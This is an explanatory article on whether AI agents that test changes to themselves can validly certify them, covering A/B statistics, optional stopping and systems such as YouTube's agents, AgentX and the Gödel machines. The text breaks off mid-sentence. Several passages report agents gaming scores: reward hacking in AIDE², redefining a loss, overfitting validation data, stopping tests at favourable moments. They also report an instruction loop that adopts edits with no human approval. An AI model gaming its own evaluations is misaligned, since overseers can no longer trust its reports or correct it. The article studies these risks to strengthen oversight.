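# Can an AI research agent validly certify its own improvements by experiment?

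## What would an experiment have to show to certify an improvement?

An A/B test randomly assigns users or tasks to either the current version of a system or a changed one, then compares the outcomes. Web companies rely on these tests because their staff are bad at predicting which changes will help. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of the promising ideas that teams built at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the metric they targeted. In search engines, which had already been improved by years of tuning, 80 to 90% failed.

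Some AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks over many steps, now test changes to themselves. Such an agent proposes a change to its own prompt, tools, code or weights, measures the new version against the old one, interprets the result, and then adopts or recommends the change. An agent self-certifies when it justifies adopting its own update with experiments that it designs, runs or interprets. Whether self-certification can be valid depends on what any experiment must establish to support adopting a change, whoever runs it.

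### From random assignment to a decision

Suppose an agent answers customer-support requests. The version in use is the incumbent, and a version with a rewritten prompt is the candidate to replace it. In one week 4,000 requests come in, each from a different customer, and a random procedure sends 2,000 to each version. The incumbent resolves 1,200 of its requests, or 60%. The candidate resolves 1,280, or 64%. Because the assignment is random, both groups get roughly the same mix of easy and hard requests, so the four-percentage-point difference comes either from the new prompt or from chance.

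The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves such a difference. For two success rates it is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0153,

or about 1.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference gives a 95% confidence interval, here from about 1.0 to 7.0 points. The whole interval lies above zero, so a rule that asks only for that would adopt the candidate. A more demanding rule might refuse it. If the new prompt costs more to run and the operator wants at least two points of gain in return, these data do not yet show that much.

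The formula treats the 4,000 requests as independent. If only 200 customers had sent them, each customer's habits would affect twenty results on average, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend randomising by user for most online tests, so that a returning user sees the same version each time.

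The null hypothesis in this example is that both versions resolve requests at the same rate. The p-value, about 0.009 here, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, many experimenters call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. That rule has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that over many valid tests of changes that do nothing, one in twenty comes out significant. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size. With 2,000 requests per version, the power is about 74% for a true gain of four points and about 25% for a true gain of two points. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power takes four times as many users.

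A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of valid uses, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference. Nor does a p-value of 0.009 mean that the candidate has a 0.9% chance of being useless. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

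*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a small p-value bears on all of a test's assumptions together, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its result. Experimenters tend to treat it as evidence against the null hypothesis alone, and this misreading matters more for certification than the others. A tiny p-value may mean that the candidate is better or that something in the experiment broke. When a 2012 test of longer advertisement titles on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, raised revenue by 12%, an automatic alert flagged the figure as too high, because gains of that size usually come from faults such as logging the same sale twice. This gain was real, and Microsoft replicated it several times.

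### The self-improvement loop

A self-improving agent tests its updates in a loop. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides this loop into a solver that performs tasks, a proposer that generates candidates, and a gate that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. If J is a version's expected score over all the tasks it may meet, the true gain from an update is J(candidate) − J(incumbent). Nobody observes this gain directly, so the experiment estimates it and the gate uses the estimate to accept or reject the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round.

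The simplest gate, a greedy one, accepts any candidate with a higher measured score than the incumbent. In the support example, a greedy gate would accept a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent almost half the time, and it would still accept one that truly resolves 59% of requests about a quarter of the time. Adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is a false acceptance. In a loop, this error can affect later rounds because later proposals build on the faulty version.

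Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, ran a small loop of this kind with an image classifier. (The title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful.) They trained the classifier for 90 passes through its data, then trained three copies for 20 more passes at different learning rates, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. The procedure picked the copy that did best on a set of development images, froze it, and only then tested it against the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

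Unlike a customer, an image can be given to both versions, so the comparison depends on the cases where only one version is right. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the right one in such a case. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, and the candidate passed the gate. The second round started from the adopted model. Its best copy had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on 25,000 new draws, only the copy was right on 401 and only the incumbent on 405, so the copy failed the gate and the incumbent was kept.

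### Four jobs

Each turn of the loop involves four steps, which one agent may do alone or share with others. Designing the test means choosing the metric, the tasks, the sample size and how much loss to tolerate. Running it means assigning the tasks, keeping both versions unchanged and stopping as planned. Interpreting it means deciding which records to exclude, which analysis to apply and what the output supports. Authorising adoption requires a judgement about drawbacks and risks, which a p-value does not provide.

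An experimenter can bias the result at every stage, even without being dishonest. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a US Veterans Administration trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that failed because physicians influenced which patients got the drug. Similar British trials kept the assignment blind and succeeded. The physicians had a stake in the outcome and could influence the assignment, and an agent that tests its own update is in the same position.

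For this reason, several proposed designs separate proposing an update from deciding whether to adopt it. In Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the proposer may search however it likes but does not control the audit that decides. The audit uses data gathered after the candidate is final, and separate checks cover permissions and resource limits, so a high score cannot make up for failing them. Wu and colleagues likewise put the evaluator, access to the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of past tests into a verification layer that candidates cannot rewrite. Their guarantee assumes that this layer works as declared. Self-certification is therefore a matter of degree, since an agent that only proposes updates has much less influence over the evidence than one that also runs the test, interprets the results and approves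 the update.

### What the certificate rests on

The certification argument is that the candidate outscored the incumbent by more than chance would readily explain, so it is better, and the system should therefore adopt it. Inferring "better" from "outscored" requires six premises.

1. The comparison isolates the change. The groups differ in the update and in nothing else that affects the outcome, and what happens in one group does not alter results in the other.
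2. The results did not bend the stopping rule. Ordinary p-values, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out, assume that nobody watches the data come in and stops at a good moment. Running measures of evidence called e-processes do without that assumption.
3. Somebody counted the attempts. The best of several candidates owes part of its lead to luck, and each further round is another chance of error. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, add that later candidates adapt to earlier results on the same test set, which ordinary corrections for multiple tests do not cover.
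4. The metric stands for the goal. "Resolved" might mean only that the customer gave up.
5. The analysis and the record are faithful. The reported analysis is the planned one, on all the data, and the logs allow someone else to check it.
6. The result carries over to later use. The test tasks resemble those that the adopted version will meet.

An agent can break the last premise by testing a repair only on the cases that prompted it, which is natural because proposers usually learn from failures. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore require a gain in expected reward over the full range of user tasks. They split that gain into a part from tasks the agent used to fail and a part from tasks it used to solve. In the support example, the incumbent fails on 40% of requests, so a candidate that repairs a quarter of those failures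 gains ten percentage points. If the same candidate now fails on a fifth of the 60% that the incumbent handled, it loses twelve points. It is then two points worse overall, but a test on the old failures alone would show only the gain.

Methodologists in other fields have sorted such premises into kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts their scheme to trials that give some people access to an AI system and others none, and the scheme also fits self-updates fairly well. Isolation falls under internal validity, stopping and counting under statistical conclusion validity, the metric under construct validity, and carry-over under external validity. A separate principle covers transparency and checking. An experiment can have one kind of validity and lack another, as when a flawlessly randomised test measures the wrong thing.

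A theorem can bound the errors that come from stopping early or testing often, provided its assumptions hold, but it cannot supply a good metric. Lonkar cautions that his own theorem does not prove that the evaluator measures the intended capability, that the audit tasks match deployment, or that the agent does no harm through actions nobody measured.

If a premise fails, the experiment no longer certifies the update, which may or may not be an improvement. Upworthy, a US media site, tested rival headlines on its readers for years, and researchers later published an archive of 32,487 of these experiments. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in an *Author Correction* to that archive that a caching fault had probably stopped the site from assigning headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014. It may have affected 7,004 tests, 22% of the archive. Some of the winning headlines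 from those months may well have been better than their rivals, but the affected tests are no longer good evidence that they were.

Much the same is true when the premises hold but the evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues stress that rejecting their second candidate did not show that it was harmful. On a final set of 12,804 images, it scored 0.04 points higher than the model the gate kept. Lonkar therefore asks for three recorded outcomes: accepted, rejected and inconclusive. A cautious system keeps the current version after a rejection or an inconclusive result, but a developer who reads "inconclusive" as "worse" will discard ideas that only needed a larger test.

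### What exactly the certificate covers

A certificate must also specify what is being certified, and the observations have to match it. The simplest case is a single model or agent, frozen before the test. Each observation is then a pair of scores on a newly drawn task, one for the candidate and one for the incumbent. Enough pairs can show that this particular candidate does better than the incumbent on average over tasks of that kind.

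Certifying a training procedure requires different evidence from certifying a single trained model. Training involves randomness, so the same recipe produces a somewhat different model on each run, and each observation has to be a fresh pair of training runs, one under each recipe. Testing one trained model on 25,000 images gives a lot of information about that model, but it still covers only one training run. The baseline also changes, from the original model to a model trained for the same time under the old recipe. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, the adopted model scored 12.0 points above the original on the final images, while a copy trained for the same extra 20 passes at the old learning rate scored 3.4 points above it. The lower learning rate therefore accounts for only 8.6 of the 12.0 points, and that estimate rests on one run. An agent that concludes from this that it should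 lower the learning rate in future has adopted a rule that its certificate does not cover.

Certifying a product change as an improvement requires observing people using the product. The unit of observation is usually a user, followed for long enough to give a meaningful outcome. The experiment tests everything that changes for that user, including speed, cost and layout as well as the model, so a better product result need not mean a better model. The result is even weaker evidence of a better model when the models keep learning during the test. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, observes that competing versions typically learn from pooled data, so the candidate and the incumbent each train partly on behaviour the other produced. After full adoption, the candidate would learn only from its own users, which the experiment did not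 test.

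## Which systems already test their own updates?

Google and the Chinese company Kuaishou have described agents that change their video recommendation systems and test the changes on live users. Google runs its system on YouTube, and Kuaishou runs its own on its short-video app. Several research groups have instead built agents that rewrite their own code. A program scores each new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose answers are marked automatically.

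### YouTube

A neural network ranks the videos that YouTube's watch page offers next. It trains on a reward calculated from each viewing session, but the company's goal is long-term satisfaction, which shows only after days or weeks of live use. Engineers used to improve the network by hand, trying new training settings, network structures and reward formulas. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model, that now do most of this work.

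The offline agent wakes every five minutes. It proposes changes of roughly ten lines to a model definition of roughly a thousand, trains the changed model on recent user data, and scores it without showing it to any user. The usual score is the loss, the error in the model's predictions. If the change redefines the reward, losses are no longer comparable, because predicting clicks alone is easier than predicting clicks and satisfaction. The agent then uses a substitute score, such as the correlation between the model's predictions and long watches. A shared journal holds every configuration tried, with its results.

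Once a day, the online agent reads the journal and ranks the candidates by their predicted performance on the company's main metrics, within guardrails such as a cap on how far one metric may rise. When a candidate enters the top group, the agent trains it and gives it live traffic. While the candidate stays in the group, it keeps its traffic and the agent records its latest metrics in the journal. When the candidate drops out, the agent ends the experiment. The length of a test therefore depends on how a language model ranks the candidates each day, given the results so far.

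Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. In between, the agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the human workflow. Wang, Wu and colleagues do not report training runs on stored data separately from tests on live users. An experiment that used to take an engineer one to ten hours a week now takes none. Language-model fees came to about $20,000 over six months.

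The gains are small percentages, but they apply to a very large number of viewers. Switching to a different optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training, raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. A new reward formula raised it by 0.05%. The agents also retuned four reward settings in two weeks, using only live results, after engineers had tried for months without finding values that improved both the site-wide metric and the page's own. Another of the seven changes listed for this page had no statistically significant effect on either metric but made training four times faster. The case for adopting it is therefore that it speeds up training without being noticeably worse, although its confidence interval for the site-wide metric includes a loss of 0.05%.

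Wang, Wu and colleagues compared these gains with every launch on the same page over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the page's own metric. This is decent evidence that the agents can find changes worth launching, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which changes those are, because the comparison covers only launched changes.

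The journal has a large effect on what the agents find. In a side experiment, the team ran each version of the offline agent six times, with 70 ideas per run. Agents that saw the full history, sorted by score, reached much lower losses than agents that saw none. So earlier results shape later candidates, the dependence that Sun and colleagues warn about.

### Kuaishou's AgentX

*AgentX* (Lao, Pan et al., 2026) divides the work among three agents. A brainstorm agent uses past launch reviews, code documentation, user data and research papers to turn a loose aim into a short list of possible experiments. A developing agent writes the code for an approved idea, puts it behind a switch that is off by default, and tests it in trial runs. An evaluation agent chooses which users will get the change, reads the daily metrics and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A change is kept only if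 it shows a statistically significant gain above a minimum size on the main metric, without unacceptable damage elsewhere.

In one case, the agents aimed to raise watch time. The brainstorm agent suggested five ideas and chose one, which was to rank videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them. The developing agent coded this as a multiplier on the existing ranking score. In the live test, per-capita watch time rose by 0.034% and a separate metric, user watch time, rose by 0.021%, neither distinguishable from chance. The evaluation agent judged the idea promising but noisy, since bait videos also get shared. The brainstorm agent then designed a second version that ignored weak signals, gave the signal a weight that depended on how active the user was, and started from a different base score. User watch time rose by 0.071% with this version. The evaluation agent's interpretation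 of a failed test determined the next test, so interpretation matters even when no change is adopted.

Three copies of the system ran for three weeks on Kuaishou's main feed and its local-services business. They produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached live tests and ten qualified for full rollout. Validation rejected 268 ideas before coding began, about 65% of them because another experiment was already using the setting they needed to change. The eight successful changes to the main feed raised time spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561%, and the two in local services brought more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

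Per week, each copy produced 3.7 times as much app-time gain as an engineer working by hand. It did this by trying more ideas, although an engineer's idea was about twice as likely to reach rollout (5.1% against 2.7%). The 0.561% gain averages about 0.07% for each of the eight changes. If it was calculated by adding separate test results, the total is only right if the gains do not overlap. A single test comparing all eight changes together against none of them would measure the total directly.

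People intervene at several points in the system, although Lao and colleagues call it autonomous. A reviewer approves, revises, defers or rejects the shortlisted ideas before any coding. The evaluation agent's written instructions forbid it to create an A/B test, so a person must create the test and give the agent its name. The agent then looks for a free group of users and fills in the settings. A person must also explicitly authorise the gradual rollout of those settings. If a change moderately harms a guardrail metric, the agent passes the decision to a human reviewer, who may still approve the change if the gain is large enough.

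AgentX has a second loop, which rewrites the agents' instructions. A language model reads a sample of records from past sessions alongside one agent's current instructions and describes what the instructions lack, such as a requirement to cite evidence for each idea. Another model call edits the instructions to address this. The system then turns requests from past sessions into standalone tasks, runs the agent on each task with both the old and new instructions, and has a language model score the outputs. If the new instructions score higher by more than a set margin and pass a safety check, they go into production. The loop edits one agent at a time and leaves everything else fixed, so that a change in score can be traced to the edit.

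The instruction loop is closer than the product experiments to the loop of proposer, incumbent and acceptance gate. It compares two versions of the same agent, the incumbent and the candidate, without involving live users. The published rule has no step for a person to approve the edit.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the program around the model that holds the prompts, the tools and the procedure for tackling a task. The systems in this group rewrite the harness and leave the language model unchanged.

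*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The program then tests this copy, the child, on ten coding tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the program adds another 140 tasks if the child solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the archive's top two.

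This design's archive keeps any child agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench includes two such drops in score. Scores affect which agents reproduce and which one the researchers report at the end.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was 16.5 points rather than 24, as one would expect if the search had partly picked an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. The transfer results are better evidence because the search never used them. The agent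 developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, and the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found weak support for it. It compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), an earlier system that, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), has the best-scoring agent write the next edit. The scores that guide these two searches correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually performed.

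Their own system judges an agent by its whole family:

estimated potential = tests passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tests taken by the agent and its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 26 of 40, while agent B passes 6 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 40. B scores higher than A, but A and its descendants together passed 60% of their tasks, compared with 40% for B and its descendants, so the search is more likely to build on A. With this combined estimate, the correlations rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

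The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests its agents more flexibly. At each step it either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task, so an agent that keeps failing does not use up a full round of tests. When the budget runs out, it returns the agent with the best cautious estimate instead of the one with the highest raw score. For example, an agent that passed 9 of 10 tasks has a higher pass rate than one that passed 80 of 100, but a lower cautious estimate. If that estimate is the value that the true pass rate exceeds with 95% probability, assuming all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, the first agent gets about 64% and the second more than 70%. On SWE-bench, the system's best agent reached 56.67%, while the two rival methods reached 50% and 53.33%.

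The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied a simpler loop to model training in his 2026 project autoresearch. A coding agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains for a fixed time, and keeps the edit if the loss on validation data falls, which makes the loop a greedy gate. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports 700 overnight experiments. In *research loops and self-improvement*, a solo project that builds on Karpathy's idea, the agent may edit only some files and may not change the loss function. Without that restriction, an agent could lower its loss by redefining it.

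AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has an inner loop, which is a research agent that runs experiments to improve a piece of code, and an outer loop, which rewrites that agent to make it more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the outer loop grades each version of the agent on data held out from the agent's own experiments. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog summary, the run took eight days. The best version matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had refined over two years on four outside benchmarks not used in the run.

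On another set of held-out tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task as intended) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' own agent. The drop is encouraging because the outer loop was not optimizing for it. But a research agent that games about a third of such tasks is a poor judge of its own experiments, and a held-out score protects against this only if the agent has not found a way to game that score too.

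### How good are agents at this work?

Companies choose which of their systems' results to publish, so an outside benchmark is useful. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents working code for six recommendation models, with one graphics processor and 12 hours to improve each model. The agents could check their progress on validation data but never saw the answers to the final test. The team ran each of seven combinations of language model and harness three times on each task.

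Averaged over the three runs, the agents beat the original model in 35 of the 42 task-agent pairs, and the mean relative gain was 16.1%. Most of the gain came from newer models that generate recommendations, where it averaged 29.2%, compared with 3.1% on the older problem of predicting clicks.

The exception, IntSR, is more informative for self-certification. IntSR is a model that handles both search and recommendation, and five of the seven combinations finished below the model they had started with. Each agent could keep, revise or discard its changes based on its own validation results, and submitted the version it considered best. Tian and colleagues suspect that the agents overfitted the validation data or improved one task while worsening the other. With three runs each, the evidence against any single combination is weak, and for three of the five, the shortfall was smaller than the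 standard deviation between runs.

Tian and colleagues also had a language model classify the 4,425 experiments that the agents ran. Engineering adjustments made up 91.7%. Of all experiments, 59.0% combined the predictions of several models and 26.2% tuned numerical settings. Only 8.3% changed the features, the architecture or the training objective. Combining models often improves accuracy, but it takes more compute than running one model, and the benchmark's accuracy scores do not account for the difference.

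One agent scored 13.35% higher on average when given a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries than when it brainstormed its own. Across all tasks, more novel solutions also tended to have larger gains, with a correlation of 0.79. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some tasks had more room for both novelty and improvement.

### Who does what

The table shows who holds each job in these systems. AgentX appears twice because its two loops have different rules.

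| System | Proposes | Runs the test | Stops it | Interprets | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Offline agent, from an engineer's initial idea | Offline agent on stored data, online agent on live users | Online agent, by daily ranking | Online agent, then engineers | Engineers, on reviewing the final metrics |
| AgentX, product changes | Brainstorm agent, with human review | Evaluation agent, after a person creates the test | Evaluation agent, within set minimum and maximum durations | Evaluation agent | People |
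| AgentX, own instructions | Language model | Automatic replay of old and new versions | End of the replay tasks | Language model as judge | Score margin and safety check |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Parent agent | Fixed program | Preset task counts | Benchmark's tests | Fixed program keeps every working version |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Parent agent | Fixed program | Fixed program, task by task | Benchmark's tests, pooled by family | Fixed rule picks the final agent |
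| Autoresearch | Coding agent | Coding agent | Fixed training time | Coding agent, from the validation loss | Coding agent, if the loss falls |
| AIDE² | Outer loop | Outer loop | Fixed evaluation budget | Held-out score | Outer loop |
| AutoRSE | Agent under test | Agent under test | Agent, within 12 hours | Agent, from validation data | Agent picks its entry; hidden test scores it |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by how far the loop runs without people and by what it improves. What the loop improves matters as much here as how far it runs without people. YouTube's agents and AgentX's main loop certify changes that they proposed to a product, but those changes do not alter the agents. A new reward formula for YouTube, for example, does not make Gemini better at research. Autoresearch and AutoRSE improve a model or the way it is trained. Only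 AIDE², AgentX's instruction loop and the two Gödel machines change the agent itself, and they change its harness or instructions, not the underlying language model.

In the two companies' product experiments, people make the final decision, so the systems only partly certify themselves. How much human review adds depends on what the reviewers see. At YouTube, engineers review metrics that the online agent collected from experiments it chose to start and continue. They can reject a weak result, but to judge a strong one they would also need to read the journal to learn how many other candidates the agents had tried.

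In the Gödel machines, by contrast, nobody approves each new version, but the agent does not decide whether it is accepted either. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents propose new versions and fixed code certifies them. The agents cannot modify the program that picks parents and maintains the archive. In Autoresearch, the agent runs the comparison and acts on the result, although it can be prevented from changing the measure.

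AgentX's instruction loop goes furthest in automating its own updates. Language models diagnose problems, edit the instructions, write the test tasks and score the results, and an edit goes into production if it meets a numerical threshold. Later A/B tests measure the product changes that the edited agent proposes, but they do not compare the edited agent with its predecessor. Lao and colleagues report that over three weeks the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60 and weekly successes rose from two to five, which they attribute to the system's self-improvement. They describe no parallel group that kept the old instructions, so better code templates or the ordinary settling-in of a new system could account for some of the rise.

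## What goes wrong when the agent decides when to stop?

At both YouTube and Kuaishou, an agent sees the results of each live experiment as they arrive and influences how long the experiment runs. Using the results so far to decide when to end an experiment is called optional stopping, and it makes an ordinary p-value invalid.

Suppose the new prompt in the customer-support example makes no difference. A single analysis at the end of the week still has a 5% chance of a significant result. But if the agent checks every evening and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a lucky run up to Wednesday ends the test as a success, even if Thursday's requests would have cancelled it out. If Wednesday's result isn't significant, the test continues, and Thursday's check is another opportunity for a false positive.

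Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast this error grows over a realistic number of looks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the standard figures for equally spaced looks and the stricter threshold that brings the overall error rate back to 5%.

| Looks at the data | False positive rate, testing at 0.05 each time | Threshold per look for 5% overall |
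|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Ten looks at one test give at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten unrelated tests, because the looks share much of their data. (The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five looks, but that is the figure for ten.) The rate reaches 37% at 100 looks and 53% at 1,000, and an experimenter who never stops looking will eventually get a significant result from a useless change. A program can easily check after every task, whereas people check a dashboard only now and then.

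The inflation is milder for plain counts of wins and losses, because an exact test cannot reach significance on the first few pairs. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reports a false positive rate of 11% after 20 pairs and 23% after 100, with a check after every pair. About half of all these false positives favour the incumbent, so no gate would adopt a candidate because of them. With ten looks, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent therefore has about a 10% chance of a falsely significant win, compared with 2.5% for one look.

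### Stopping, extending and dropping

Pocock's figures are for an experimenter who stops at the first success. Stopping then makes false acceptances more common and also exaggerates the gain, because the test ends when the measured gain is high.

Extending a test only when its result is inconclusive raises the false positive rate, even though more data is normally better, because a test that succeeds the first time never gets a second analysis that could reverse the verdict. If an agent doubles the sample whenever the first analysis is not significant, and accepts significance at either analysis, the false positive rate is 8%, as it is for any two equally spaced analyses.

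Dropping losers early does not raise the false positive rate, and may lower it, because a useless candidate cannot win by luck after the agent drops it. But the agent may also drop good candidates that start badly. In the support example, each version handles about 286 requests a day, so the difference after one day has a standard error of about four points. A candidate with a true gain of two points would have a 31% chance of trailing the incumbent after the first day and a 10% chance after the full week.

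A candidate dropped at a low point also leaves an overly pessimistic record, and both systems learn from their records. According to *AgentX*, the evaluation agent files every failed live test with a cause, and the system consults these files in later brainstorming to avoid directions that have already failed. For example, after a ranking boost for infrequent users hurt retention, the system would treat the same combination as high-risk. If the first result was bad luck, the system is unlikely to run the experiment that would correct it.

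### What AgentX and the YouTube system disclose

AgentX's evaluation agent can make all three choices, through its verdicts of keep, extend and discard. Its monitoring instructions partly constrain these choices by setting a minimum and maximum test duration and letting the agent judge significance only on complete daily data. The agent uses real-time figures only to check that the test is running properly. These rules prevent it from declaring success because of chance results on the first afternoon.

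Minimum and maximum durations do not remove the problem of repeated checks between them. *AgentX* gives no values for these limits. If they were 7 and 14 days, analyses on those two days alone would produce a false positive rate of 8%, and daily checks in between would raise it further. The published decision rule requires statistical significance, but neither it nor the monitoring instructions include a stricter threshold for repeated checks. The agent may also shorten or shift the observation window when data is missing, which changes the end date after results have started to come in. The required minimum gain and human authorisation of each rollout offer some protection, though the published rule does not give the size of that minimum either.

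YouTube's online agent ranks candidates daily and mostly uses the ranking to drop losers. Wang and colleagues don't specify a fixed test length, a stopping threshold or a correction for repeated looks at the data. Because the ranking is relative, a candidate can also lose its place to a more promising one, regardless of its own results.

The larger risk of false acceptance comes when engineers review a surviving candidate. If they review it soon after its confidence interval first excludes zero, the interval makes the gain look more certain than it is. This matters little for the biggest gains. The new reward formula raised the watch page's own metric by 0.17%, with an interval from 0.13% to 0.22%. That gain is about seven standard errors from zero, far more than luck is likely to produce even when results are checked daily.

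The four retuned reward settings raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.08%, which corresponds to a p-value between 0.005 and 0.012, depending on rounding. Two weeks of daily rankings amount to about 15 looks at the data, and Pocock's corrected threshold for that many looks is 0.0086, in the middle of that range. If the published result comes from the agent's own two-week search, the YouTube-wide gain might not survive the correction. The 0.21% gain on the page's own metric would survive, because it is about five standard errors from zero.

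### Do human experimenters stop at significance?

*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examines this habit in people, using data from 2,101 experiments that began in April 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing web pages. Optimizely's dashboard showed each version's "chance to beat the baseline" and by default labelled a version a winner at 95%. Users could end a test whenever they liked.

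The researchers compared days when an experiment was just below a displayed 90% with days when it was just above. Experiments land on one side or the other practically at random, so a jump in the stopping rate at the line suggests that people react to the number. In some analyses, the odds of stopping rose by a factor of five to eight. The evidence is somewhat fragile, because the jump at 90% appeared in only nine of the 15 ranges around the line that the team tried, and each time under only one of two statistical models. People also stopped more readily when results were good. For losing experiments, the team found a jump only at the most extreme threshold, 1%.

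*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018) estimates that 73% of experimenters whose tests came near 90% confidence stopped because of the threshold, up from 57% in the first version of the study. It also estimates that this optional stopping raised the share of significant results that were false discoveries from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would have happened without it, because about three-quarters of the tested changes had no effect. Berman and Van den Bulte's *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022) also attributes high rates of false discovery mostly to the large share of changes that do nothing.

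A more recent study, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025), examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a large American e-commerce platform and instead found essentially no p-hacking. Simulations indicate that the study would have detected even a modest amount. Miller and Hosanagar suggest that firms may have learned from experience and that economic incentives may discourage p-hacking, and a firm that launches a useless change does bear the loss itself. As Berman and colleagues point out, an outside agency that wants to show its client a success has the opposite incentive. An agent whose developers score it on the number of successful launches has much the same incentive as the agency.

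### A p-value that allows any stopping rule

Pocock proposes fixing the number of analyses in advance and using the stricter threshold at each. He illustrates this with a lymphoma trial analysed five times. At the last analysis, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. This difference would have been significant in a single planned test. With five analyses the threshold is 0.0158, so Pocock judged the difference interesting but inconclusive.

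That works for an agent that keeps to a schedule. An agent that decides each day whether to continue needs a guarantee that holds for every possible schedule. Johari and colleagues define one. Let pₙ be the p-value after n observations, and let T be the moment the experimenter stops. T may depend in any way on the data so far, but not on data still to come. The p-values are always valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

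P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s, for every s from 0 to 1 and every such T.

If the null hypothesis is true, an always-valid p-value has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05 when the experimenter stops, however they decide when to stop. An ordinary p-value has this guarantee only when the stopping time T is fixed in advance.

One way to build such a p-value is with a betting game. As in the image-classifier experiment, both versions get the same tasks, and only tasks on which exactly one version succeeds count. A counted task is a win if the candidate succeeds and a loss if the incumbent does. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better, so the probability q of a win is at most one half on each counted task, regardless of earlier results.

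Start with a wealth of 1 and bet a fraction λ of it on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. On average, one round multiplies the wealth by

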